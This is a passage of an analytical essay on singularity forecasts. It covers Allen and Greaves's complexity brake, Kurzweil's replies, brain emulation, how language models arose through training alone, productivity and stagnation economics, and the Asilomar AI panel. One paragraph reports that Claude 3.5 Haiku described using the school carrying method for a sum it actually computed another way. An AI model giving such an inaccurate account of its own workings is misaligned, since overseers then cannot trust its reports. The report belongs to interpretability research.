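AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, restated the article as numbered premises in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. With a little more of the original detail, the argument runs:

1. A singularity by 2045 needs better software as well as faster hardware, because today's programs would not become intelligent by running faster.
2. Nobody can create that software without first having a scientific understanding of cognition.
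3. That understanding grows irregularly, and each step is harder than the one before.
4. Copying a brain does not avoid the problem, because the people making the copy must know how its parts work together.
5. AI research does not avoid it either. Its systems are narrow and brittle, and better ones will need new theories, which will also be slow to come.
6. The singularity will therefore not happen by 2045, and people will probably still be wondering at the end of the century whether it is near.

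Kurzweil accepted the first premise, which was Lanier's, and most of the second, since he planned to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. So in 2011 the two sides disagreed mainly about how quickly researchers would come to understand the brain.

Allen and Greaves conceded more than most critics. Unlike Nicolelis, they disputed only the timing of the singularity. *Existential risk from AI*, a page that reprints parts of their article, quotes them as writing that "this kind of singularity might one day occur". They reasoned that a brain has a finite number of neurons and obeys physical laws, so its complexity must have a limit. They also allowed that AI research might be the route to a singularity.

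### Why understanding might slow down

The third premise, which Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake, is that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more they have to extend and revise their theories. They wrote that evolution and experience have refined each brain circuit separately, unlike the billions of identical transistors in a computer chip, so a closer look keeps revealing more variation to explain. According to Big Think, Allen told *Forbes* that engineering a brain was like a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a jet engine. The blacksmith could measure every blade and still lack the metallurgy and the physics of hot gases, and learning either would reveal how much else there was to learn.

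Their examples of real breakthroughs came from neuroscience. One was the discovery that the cortex is organised in columns of cells that respond to similar inputs. Another was long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse after repeated signals. Such discoveries are unpredictable and force scientists to rethink what they believed was settled, so Allen and Greaves saw no reason to expect them at a steadily rising rate.

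The complexity brake argument conflates two claims, that discoveries come irregularly and that each step gets harder. Irregular discovery makes dates uncertain in both directions, because the next great insight might come next year. Only the second claim describes a brake, and Allen and Greaves gave no measure of it. AI Impacts similarly argued that slow progress and a long way to go do not show that a field will miss a particular date unless someone can say how slow and how far.

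Allen and Greaves based the fourth premise on a comparison with flight. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes them as saying that "simply having a complete diagram of bird anatomy isn't sufficient" to simulate a bird flying. They added that researchers had tried many times to link simulated neurons together and had always needed to know what the neurons were for. Later work on worms and flies supports them, since a complete wiring diagram of the worm has not been enough to emulate it.

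Paul Allen and Mark Greaves supported their fifth premise with examples that anyone could check later. They wrote that a program that played excellent chess could not use its skill in other games, and that the best medical programs held detailed knowledge of the body but could not work out that a tightrope walker would have a good sense of balance.

### Kurzweil's answer

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) reprints his opening complaint that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*. Allen's article cited only the 2001 essay on accelerating returns, and Kurzweil had written the book to answer the objections that essay provoked. The complaint was partly fair. *Responses to contrarianism in AI* lists the headings of his replies to critics, which include "The Criticism from Software" and "The Criticism from the Complexity of Neural Processing".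 But the complexity brake concerns how fast understanding grows, and Kurzweil had never measured that, as Myers had already pointed out.

The rest of his reply took up the argument in detail.

Allen objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a law of physics. Kurzweil answered that many reliable laws describe the average of unpredictable events. Nobody can say where one molecule of a gas will go, but the pressure of the gas is easy to predict. This comparison makes his law look more reliable than it is. A thimble of air holds more than 10¹⁹ molecules, while the inventions behind computing are few, and their inventors depend on one another's results and on the same sources of funding.

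**Such trends work until they stop working.** Kurzweil answered with the chain of S-curves he had used against Modis.

Kurzweil answered the objection that software is not improving as hardware does with an example from a report by President Obama's science advisers. In 1988 a production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve. By 2003 it took about a minute, which is roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The example shows that software can improve quickly, but it does not answer Allen and Greaves, because the planning problem already had an exact mathematical statement and nobody had one for intelligence.

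Allen and Greaves claimed that every circuit in the brain is unique. Kurzweil called this impossible, arguing, as he had at the Singularity Summit, that the genome is far too small to specify each one. But Allen and Greaves had said that both evolution and the environment shape the circuits, so their claim did not depend on the genome alone.

Allen argued that the brain's complexity would slow efforts to understand it. Kurzweil replied that this confused the forest with the trees. He pointed to the artificial pancreas, which engineers built without modeling every part of every cell. They worked out that one kind of cell releases insulin in response to sugar, and they reproduced that function. This approach makes sense when scientists know what an organ is for and can measure whether the substitute does it. In 2011, they could do neither for most of the cortex.

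Kurzweil answered the objection that AI is narrow by pointing to IBM's Watson, which had beaten two *Jeopardy!* champions in February 2011. Watson handled puns and metaphors, and it had acquired most of its knowledge by reading. He was right that this was broader than chess, but Watson was a large assembly of separate programs, and IBM struggled for years to make it useful in medicine.

Kurzweil also repeated that he wanted to understand the brain's principles of operation, not copy it neuron by neuron, and noted in passing that much of AI had advanced without that understanding. This turned out to be the most important point in the exchange, but neither side made much of it.

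### Must a copier understand what is copied?

Hanson attacked the fourth premise on his blog, writing that a sufficiently detailed copy of a bird's movements would fly. Engineers a century earlier built aeroplanes because they found it easier to work out the principles of flight than to imitate a bird in detail. That history does not show that anyone must understand a brain before emulating one.

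Hanson gave the fuller version of this argument in an exchange with the journalist Timothy Lee. He held that a brain is a signal processor, so to replace one, engineers need to find the few features of its activity that carry the signal and reproduce how each part turns inputs into outputs. He argued that most of the physical detail cannot matter much, because people go on thinking after a knock on the head or a dose of a drug that interferes with the chemicals between neurons. He also noted that about 200,000 people already had artificial ears. Lee answered in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* that engineers design computers to be easy to analyse but evolution did not shape brains that way, so brains probably contain features that no computer can simulate efficiently.

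The artificial ear is a weaker example than it looks because it relies on a flexible brain to make up for its crudeness. It stimulates the hearing nerve through about twenty electrodes, whereas a healthy ear has some 3,500 sensory cells, and patients spend months learning to interpret the result. A replacement for the brain itself could not rely on the brain to adapt in this way.

Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist writer, rejected the second premise. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), he argued that people can scan and model systems they do not understand, and that scanners were improving exponentially. He asked whether Allen was up to date on functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. But those changes take place over seconds, and each measurement covers a block of tissue that typically holds hundreds of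 thousands of neurons, so the method is far too coarse for copying a brain.

Other readers thought the discussion focused too much on the human brain, because a machine could surpass people without resembling them. One guessed that human-level AI would be close by the time a program could make the inference about the tightrope walker.

### The premise that failed

The article contained three possible sources for the software, and the third produced it.

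| Source of the software | Why Allen and Greaves expected it to be slow | Who favoured it | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the brain | Each discovery uncovers more to explain | Kurzweil | No agreed account of how the cortex thinks |
| Copying a brain | The copier must know how the parts work together | Hanson, Cannon | Nobody has emulated any animal |
| Building intelligence from scratch | Narrow programs, and a need for new theories | Few people in this exchange | Models with broad abilities, trained on data |

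Progress came from a method that requires very little theory of the mind. Engineers start a language model with random parameters, the adjustable values that determine what it does. The model predicts the next word or part of a word in a passage, and an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the correct answer more likely. This process repeats an enormous number of times. The engineers choose the network's size and layout, but they do not need a theory of grammar, memory or reasoning.

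The turning point came a year after the article, when a neural network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a 2015 forum post, argued that simple learning algorithms running on fast parallel hardware were a path to general AI, and perhaps the only one. That went beyond the evidence at the time, most of which came from images, speech and Atari games. *Is the singularity right around the corner?*, a January 2019 post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, still defended the older premise that nobody could build a mind before understanding natural ones. A month later OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote coherent paragraphs after learning only to predict text.

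Allen and Greaves's examples of AI's limits no longer hold. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one method, starting from the rules, although it trained a separate network for each game. A language model can now explain the rules of all three, translate the explanation and write a program to play them. It can also say why a tightrope walker needs good balance. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of a 2025 book by the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, suggests that trained systems built for a single task may have deserved the name AI all along. He sees the change since those systems as one of degree.

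Allen and Greaves had expected progress in AI to require new theories worthy of a Nobel prize. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton did share the 2024 physics prize for work on neural networks, but they had done that work in the 1980s. When Allen and Greaves's article appeared, the main ideas were already about 25 years old, and researchers lacked the computing power and data to make full use of them. Kurzweil's confidence in hardware was therefore better founded than his critics allowed, although he had expected better hardware to lead to AI through brain scans. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* makes the case by analogy with flight, treating appeals to the brain's complexity as a poor guide to when AI will arrive. In it, an advocate of the view that AI will come soon argues that the key variables are a network's size and how long it trains.

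Allen and Greaves were wrong that somebody had to understand thinking first, but their premise can be partly defended. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which a person reading eight hours a day would need around 250,000 years to finish. The model did not need a theory of cognition partly because millions of people had already written down the results of their thinking. Nobody has shown that this training method would have worked without such a record.

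### Allen's own experiment

Allen funded a test of the question. In 2014 he opened the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle under the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who later surveyed AI researchers about superintelligence. One of its first projects, Aristo, aimed to pass school science exams. The researchers gave it facts and several ways to reason about them, which was closer to the approach Allen had described than to pure prediction. In October 2015 the institute invited outsiders to compete on multiple-choice questions for thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds. Hundreds of teams entered, and the best scored 59 per cent.

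By 2019 Aristo was scoring more than 90 per cent on the questions without diagrams in New York State's science exam for the same age group. Most of the improvement came from adding language models that had learned by filling in missing words, using a technique Google published in October 2018, the month Allen died.

The institute now builds language models called Olmo and publishes the training data and code along with the finished models. In 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training text. This helps a reader check where a phrase might have come from, but a match doesn't show that the passage caused the answer, because a model can produce the same words in other ways.

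### Building without understanding

Researchers studying AI models have met the difficulty that Allen and Greaves saw in understanding the brain. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how one of their models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers said their technique gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of what the model was doing. That December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving up on fully reverse-engineering such models in favour of more limited practical aims.

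These scientists can read every parameter, repeat an experiment exactly and switch off any part of the network, none of which a neuroscientist can do with a brain. If complete understanding is still this hard, Allen and Greaves were probably right about how long it would take for a brain, but they were wrong to think that engineers would have to wait for it.

### The price of each step

The brake's other component, the rising effort each advance requires, has also held up. In 2020 OpenAI researchers measured how a language model's error in predicting text falls as the computing power used to train it grows. The error was proportional to the computing power raised to the power −0.05, so cutting it by a tenth takes about eight times as much computing power. Companies have kept improving their models by using far more of it, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power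 used to train the leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year.

Progress can stay exponential as difficulty rises if effort rises fast enough. Suppose a field has done 1,000 researcher-years of work and must double that total each time it doubles a system's ability. The next three doublings of ability then take 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 researcher-years. With a steady staff of 100, they take ten, twenty and forty years. If the accumulated work instead doubles every year, ability does too, and a chart of ability does not show the rising difficulty.

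In 2025 Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker applied this kind of reasoning to METR's time horizons. Computing power and horizons had both grown at steady rates since 2019, and in their model horizons depend on computing power. If OpenAI's spending on computing slowed as the company then projected, AI would reach a one-month horizon about seven years later than the trend implied. Horizons have since grown faster, but that does not refute the model's account of spending, because the model excluded the possibility that AI systems would do much of the research themselves, as they have begun to do at Anthropic.

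Once machines do the research, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how many times their ability doubles for each doubling of accumulated research. If the number is above one, machine researchers improve faster than the work gets harder, and progress accelerates. If it is below one, the complexity brake slows progress even though the researchers keep getting better. In a 2025 analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the number for AI software at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

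## The great stagnation as a rival account of progress

In 2011, the year Allen and Greaves argued that one science was getting harder, the American economist Tyler Cowen argued that progress had slowed across the whole economy. His short book *The Great Stagnation* gave a name to the slowdown of innovation and income growth in rich countries since about 1973. If he was right, Kurzweil was wrong about the direction of change, and most technology outside computing was improving more slowly than it had in the 1950s. Unlike Kurzweil and Modis, economists who agreed with Cowen also had a measure of progress that government statisticians publish every year.

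### What total factor productivity measures

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. It rises if a bakery buys a second oven and each baker makes more loaves an hour, even if nobody has learned anything new about baking. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output divided by a combined measure of labour and equipment. It rises when the bakers make more bread with the same ovens in the same hours. *Total Factor Productivity* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that labour productivity grew by 3.0 per cent in 2024. More capital per hour contributed 1.1 percentage points, a more skilled workforce 0.3 and TFP 1.5, which do not add up to exactly 3.0 because of rounding.

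TFP is a residual, so it also includes economies of scale, changes in how hard firms run their factories, and errors in measuring everything else. It is still the closest measure of innovation economists have. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University compiled the longest series for his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. The bureau's figures cover a slightly different part of the economy, so the two series are only roughly comparable.

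| Period | US TFP growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.9% | Gordon |
| 1970–1994 | 0.6% | Gordon |
| 1994–2004 | 1.0% | Gordon |
| 2004–2014 | 0.4% | Gordon |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

Growth of even 0.4 per cent a year is exponential if it continues. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns also requires the percentage itself to keep rising.

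### Cowen, Gordon and Thiel

In Cowen's account, Americans had lived for three centuries on "low-hanging fruit" (free land, a stock of powerful inventions, and clever children who had never had much schooling) and had picked most of it by the 1970s. He pointed out that median income, after inflation, more than doubled between 1947 and 1973 but rose only 22 per cent in the next 31 years. Median income is a poor gauge of invention, since it can stall even as technology improves if the rich take most of the gains. Total factor productivity, which does not depend on how income is distributed, slowed at about the same time.

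Gordon (2012) was gloomier, arguing in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* that the second industrial revolution, of electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water, was far more important than the first, of steam and railways. The main inventions of the second came between 1870 and 1900, and Americans took until about 1970 to get their full benefit. Computers were the third revolution, and in his view they produced only eight years of faster growth, from 1996 to 2004.

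Gordon thought much of the second industrial revolution could happen only once. In 1885 the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, and running water could end that work only once. Travel got faster until the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958, and airliners now fly a little slower than the 707 to save fuel. This is the S-curve argument again, and Kurzweil's reply still applies: new curves can start in unexpected places, as telecommunications did. But Gordon could answer, as Modis could not, that the new curve had already arrived with the computer and had not restored the growth rates of the 1950s.

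By Gordon's figures, income per person in the leading economy roughly tripled in the five centuries to 1800 and almost doubled in the next one. It then doubled in 28 years, from 1929 to 1957, and again in 31. He drew a curve on which the next doubling takes until about 2100, and called it a "provocative fantasy". Much of his pessimism came from six "headwinds" unrelated to invention, among them an ageing population, inequality and debt. He subtracted their effects from a growth rate that assumed innovation would continue at its recent pace. Two years later, Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, forecast annual growth of 1.3 per cent in labour productivity for the whole economy and 0.9 per cent in output per person.

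Gordon liked to ask audiences whether they would rather keep everything invented before 2002, including running water and indoor toilets, or keep everything invented since and give up plumbing. According to the Bush Center, he says that they "guffaw" because the answer is obvious. But the comparison is unfair, because plumbing took about forty years to spread through American cities and the iPad had been on sale for only two.

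The most quoted complaint came from the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm, Founders Fund, published a manifesto in 2011 with the line "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", a reference to Twitter's limit on the length of a message. Thiel thought computing had advanced quickly while energy, transport and medicine had stalled. He put much of the blame on regulation, which a government could change, whereas it could not repeat the one-time inventions in Gordon's account.

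Thiel also supported the singularitarians. He gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, and KurzweilAI's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) lists him as a speaker, along with Vinge, Kurzweil and two of the movement's critics, Horgan and Zorpette. This is consistent with his view of stagnation, since a person can think that progress in general has stalled and that one branch of it, machine intelligence, might still change everything.

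### Why research buys less

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, is the best study of what lies behind the slowdown. They started from an identity:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be adding less to growth. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, a firmer basis than Huebner's counts of notable innovations.

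"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, uses Moore's law as an example of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end each doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers. In the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s, while growth did not rise. The paper calculates that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate.

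The finding depends on measuring progress in percentages. Measured by the number of transistors each engineer added to a chip, research productivity soared between 1971 and 2014. Percentages are the right unit here because the question is how much research it takes to sustain exponential growth. Kurzweil had also said that a successful technology attracts more money, but his graph of calculating machines did not show how fast that spending was growing.

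### A singularity in the past

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a half-serious blog post, the Carnegie Mellon statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote that the singularity had already happened, that "we call it 'the industrial revolution'", and that it was over by the end of 1918. He found in that period the features that singularitarians expect. Technology had grown so fast and so unpredictably that even geniuses failed to foresee it. People had merged their lives with machines and built vast, inhuman systems for processing information, which Shalizi identified as markets and bureaucracies.

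His dates fit Gordon's inventions well, although by Gordon's figures the fastest rise in incomes came after 1928. The post shows well that a change can be as strange as Vinge's and still leave people recognisably human afterwards, but it is not evidence that such a change can't happen again. Hanson also counted the industrial revolution as a singularity, and took it as a reason to expect another.

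### What a slowdown does to the forecasts

Kurzweil held that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so by 2026 it should be about six times what it was in 2000. Annual growth in total factor productivity has been roughly 1 per cent since 2019, as it was in the 1990s. Kurzweil replied to such figures that official statistics ignore most improvements in quality. That is partly true, but unless they miss nearly all improvement, technology as a whole is not accelerating. The productivity record is the most damaging evidence against the law of accelerating returns. It does not contradict his graph of computing, since computers can improve quickly while the rest of the economy does not.

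Forecasters once had a real acceleration to extrapolate. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and predicted in *Science* that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day passed last month with a little over eight billion people alive. The curve had fitted well because more people meant more inventors, more inventions meant more food, and more food meant more people. This loop broke in the 1960s, when population growth began to slow as richer parents chose to have fewer children.

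This history explains why the stagnation argument, though strong against Kurzweil, hardly applies to Good. His argument begins with a machine that can do research, which no economy had in the years Cowen and Gordon studied. Companies could copy such a machine as fast as they could build computers to run it. Gains from its research could again pay for more researchers, without population growth.

Bloom and his co-authors' results also matter to an intelligence explosion, because research gets harder for machines too. Davidson and Houlden's test for AI software measures how many times ability doubles for each doubling of accumulated research. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort doubled just over four times, a ratio of about five, which is far above the threshold of one. For the economy as a whole, effort has doubled four and a half times since the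 1930s and TFP fewer than two times, so the ratio is well under one. In chips, the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, machine researchers could therefore have improved fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty, had they existed. That conclusion is rough, since a chip twice as dense does not make a researcher twice as good, and chip research also needs factories that take years to build.

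### Lags and missing output

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, answered Cowen within months in their book *Race Against the Machine*. They thought digital technology was advancing so quickly that workers and companies could not keep up, and that people were mistaking the result for stagnation. They have since defended this view with two arguments.

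One proposed explanation for the slowdown is mismeasurement. Gross domestic product, or GDP, counts what people pay for, and search engines are free to use. When Brynjolfsson and two colleagues asked Americans in 2017 how much money they would need to give up search engines for a year, the median answer was about $17,500. Much of this value is real, but it can explain a slowdown only if statisticians are missing more than they used to, and they have always missed a lot. GDP never captured what antibiotics were worth to a dying patient, for example. Chad Syverson, a Chicago economist who has often written with Brynjolfsson, calculated in 2017 that the slowdown had cost the United States about $2.7 trillion a year in output, far more than most estimates of the uncounted value of digital goods.

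The argument from lags is better. Factory owners took about thirty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they first had to redesign their buildings around small motors. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) considered four explanations for slow growth, namely false hopes, mismeasurement, a few firms taking all the gains, and lags, and judged lags the most important.

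They later described a "productivity J-curve", which a hypothetical firm can illustrate. A hundred employees make 100 units a year. One year, ten of them stop making units and reorganise the firm around AI. Statisticians record 90 units for the same hours and report that productivity fell by a tenth, because they don't count the reorganisation as output. The next year, all hundred employees make units again and produce 120. Measured productivity rises by a third with no new equipment to explain it, though the true gain was smaller and began earlier.

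In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), Syverson writes that for earlier technologies the underestimate of productivity growth could last well over a decade. He concludes that even persistently slow growth would not show that AI is having no effect. A believer in stagnation could fairly object that this makes the J-curve almost impossible to refute in the meantime, but a bet with an end date avoids the problem.

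### The Gordon–Brynjolfsson bet

Brynjolfsson bet Gordon that American productivity in private business outside farming would grow by more than 1.8 per cent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. That threshold was well above the 1.1 per cent average that Gordon had noted for the 2010s. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) puts the stakes at $400 and quotes Brynjolfsson calling the wager "more of a reputational bet".

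Brynjolfsson is well ahead in the bet. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 5 November, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), that labour productivity had grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. If growth has averaged the same 2.2 per cent over the quarters the bet has covered so far, Gordon needs it to average less than about 1 per cent a year until the end of 2029, so he would lose even if it fell back to its 2007 to 2019 rate. Fourteen forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put Brynjolfsson's chance at 66 per cent, which looks too low on these figures.

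He would be winning with growth of 2.2 per cent, exactly the American average since 1947. A decade at that rate would count against Gordon's forecast, but it would be a return to normal, whereas Kurzweil's law predicts acceleration.

### Whether AI is behind the recovery

Brynjolfsson thinks AI has begun to raise productivity. In February he wrote in the *Financial Times* that the United States was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", and Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025. The bureau now puts the 2025 figure at 2.3 per cent, down from 3.2 per cent in 2024, and growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 per cent. In its March figures, TFP growth also fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025. METR's time horizons grew faster than ever over the same two years, so the ability of the best AI systems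 doesn't explain the year-to-year changes in the productivity figures.

McAfee expects his co-author to win, but in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026) he also reports a more cautious reading of the data. Daniel Rock, a colleague of both men, thinks any AI effect in the statistics comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, is still too new to show up.

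Syverson found that the recovery dates from about mid-2022, when spending on AI was still small, so AI is unlikely to have started it. He also found that industries that had adopted more AI by 2025 had tended to speed up more, but he compared so few that the pattern could be chance. Retail uses little AI but improved a lot. Leaving it out more than doubles the correlation, but he admits that doing so is risky. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, similarly judged AI's effect on national productivity small so far, and noted that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

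### Writing code and releasing it

The effects of AI should show up first in software, and the most informative study there is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). It matched records of when more than 100,000 developers used AI tools with their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who took up a tool with similar ones who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain was 140 per cent with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180 per cent with agents that work on their own.

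The gains from AI shrank between development and use. Developers with AI started 50 per cent more projects but made only 30 per cent more releases, MIT Sloan reported in September. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found somewhat more new apps but no increase in total use.

Their explanation is that AI and human work are weak substitutes. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25. The elasticity is zero when each input is useless without the other, like a left and a right shoe, and rises as one can more easily replace the other. If a release needs AI work and human work in equal measure, combined with that elasticity, a 180 per cent increase in AI work raises output by 24 per cent. An infinite amount of AI work would raise it by only 26 per cent, because people still have to decide what to build, check it and take responsibility for it.

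This supports the economists who think that people and organisations set the pace, a position that Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan extended to AI in general in November 2026. But an elasticity describes a division of labour at one time. If AI systems also learn to check and decide, the human half shrinks, and Hanson's rising water covers the plateau. In his slides for Princeton's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), Bloom describes both explosive, self-reinforcing growth and growth held back by its weakest links, and warns that the two will be hard to tell apart for many years.

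### What the stagnationists think now

Cowen expected the stagnation to end. According to his book's subtitle, America would "(eventually) feel better", and by the end of 2020 he was suggesting that the stagnation might be over, with the mRNA vaccines as one sign. In April 2025 he declared that OpenAI's o3 model was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. Yet earlier that year he had guessed that AI would add only about half a percentage point to annual growth. He argued that as AI makes some things cheap, the things it has not improved, such as much of health care, education and government, make up a growing share of the economy. Half a point would still make a country about 16 per cent richer after thirty years than it would otherwise have been.

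Thiel told *The New York Times* in June 2025 that AI was probably on the scale of the Internet in the late 1990s and might add about a percentage point to growth for ten or fifteen years. Gordon has changed his view the least. He told Marketplace in March 2025, "It's not going to be a revolution," but added that he would be happy to be surprised.

Economists who are much more impressed by AI still expect moderate growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but think growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. Their baseline is 4 or 5 per cent, about double the recent rate. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found published forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth ranging from 0.1 to 30 percentage points.

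Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of a bet that Ben Moll made in August against the philosopher William MacAskill and others. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against Moll's $240,000, so the bet is fair to someone who puts the chance of such growth at 20 per cent. Moll already grants the explosion in capabilities and is betting only on its effect on output, so a win for him would not refute Good's argument.

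## How AI researchers came to distrust takeoff arguments

In 2009, a panel of leading AI researchers said they did not expect an explosion in AI capabilities. In 2026, Moll and other economists granted that one had begun. For much of the time in between, a researcher who took takeoff seriously risked looking foolish. One possible reason is that singularity claims had a reputation as religion or hype. But researchers also had technical objections, and their field's history of broken promises made them wary of new ones.

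### The Asilomar panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. He set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, and AAAI asked it to report on "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about the subject. Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University.

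AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including Sebastian Thrun, whose driverless car won a desert race in 2005, and Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard machine learning textbook. It also lists Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, two of the best-known sceptics of the following decade. After months of email and telephone calls, most of the panel met for a weekend in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

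One group studied near-term problems such as privacy and the criminal use of AI, another studied law and ethics, and a third, on "Pace, Concerns, Control", considered the singularity. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported the third group's conclusions that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They recorded "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", about a "coming singularity" and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention back to problems researchers could act on.

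The chairs' interim report contains no argument for this view and no probabilities. Horvitz and Selman mentioned a rationale for scientists' "overall comfort" but did not explain it. *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, published in 2012 as a chapter in a book on the singularity, was still the interim version. The closest they came to giving a reason was a comparison with 1975, when biologists had just learned to alter genes and urgently needed rules. AI scientists, by contrast, openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing". Some panel members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely the different kinds were, which suggests they did not consider the question settled.

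The chairs were also plainly responding to Kurzweil. They named him as the leading voice of the utopian view and wrote that some members saw a sense of urgency among non-experts, citing his book and a forthcoming film of it as examples. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled a general feeling that the field needed careful study but no urgent action. He wrote that warnings of risk had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

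### A computer scientist and a philosopher

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who had learned AI from Selman as a student, gave fuller reasons for his doubts. He read Kurzweil's book in 2008 and responded on his blog with *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008), a title Linden also used three years later. Aaronson agreed with Kurzweil that death is bad and that machines might one day deserve rights, but disagreed about the date, guessing that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia".

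His main reason came from his own subject. People who work on problems such as P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, get used to stating a question precisely and having no idea how to answer it. They learn to look for an easier question that somebody would have to answer first, and he thought AI had many of these. He also argued that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover that it was the wrong goal, and that others had less need to worry about the singularity because a few specialists already were. He also cited the Doomsday Argument, which holds that people alive today are unlikely to be among the very first humans, and so counts against an enormous future population. His last reason was his experience of programming robots to play football.

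Aaronson called singularitarianism a religion and used the phrase "Rapture of the Nerds", but his argument did not depend on either. He wrote that the idea was compatible with all known laws of physics and might even come true.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was "confusing your ignorance of AI's key with a positive knowledge of its difficulty". He wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible when they were five years away, so nobody can tell when AI will arrive from how difficult it feels. This is a good answer to Aaronson's "millennia", but it counts equally against anyone who is confident that AI is near. Yudkowsky accepted that, and added that Moore's law would not help predict the date either. He was wrong about Moore's law, because the methods that eventually worked needed far more computing power than anybody had in 2008.

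In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers complained that academics were ignoring the singularity. He noted that Good's article had attracted little interest and that most later discussion took place on Internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. He suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" might explain the resistance. He named a few exceptions, including Bostrom, Hanson and Moravec, as well as Hofstadter, who had organised symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000.

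Chalmers restated Good's argument so that a critic would have to choose which step to reject:

1. There will be AI at the human level.
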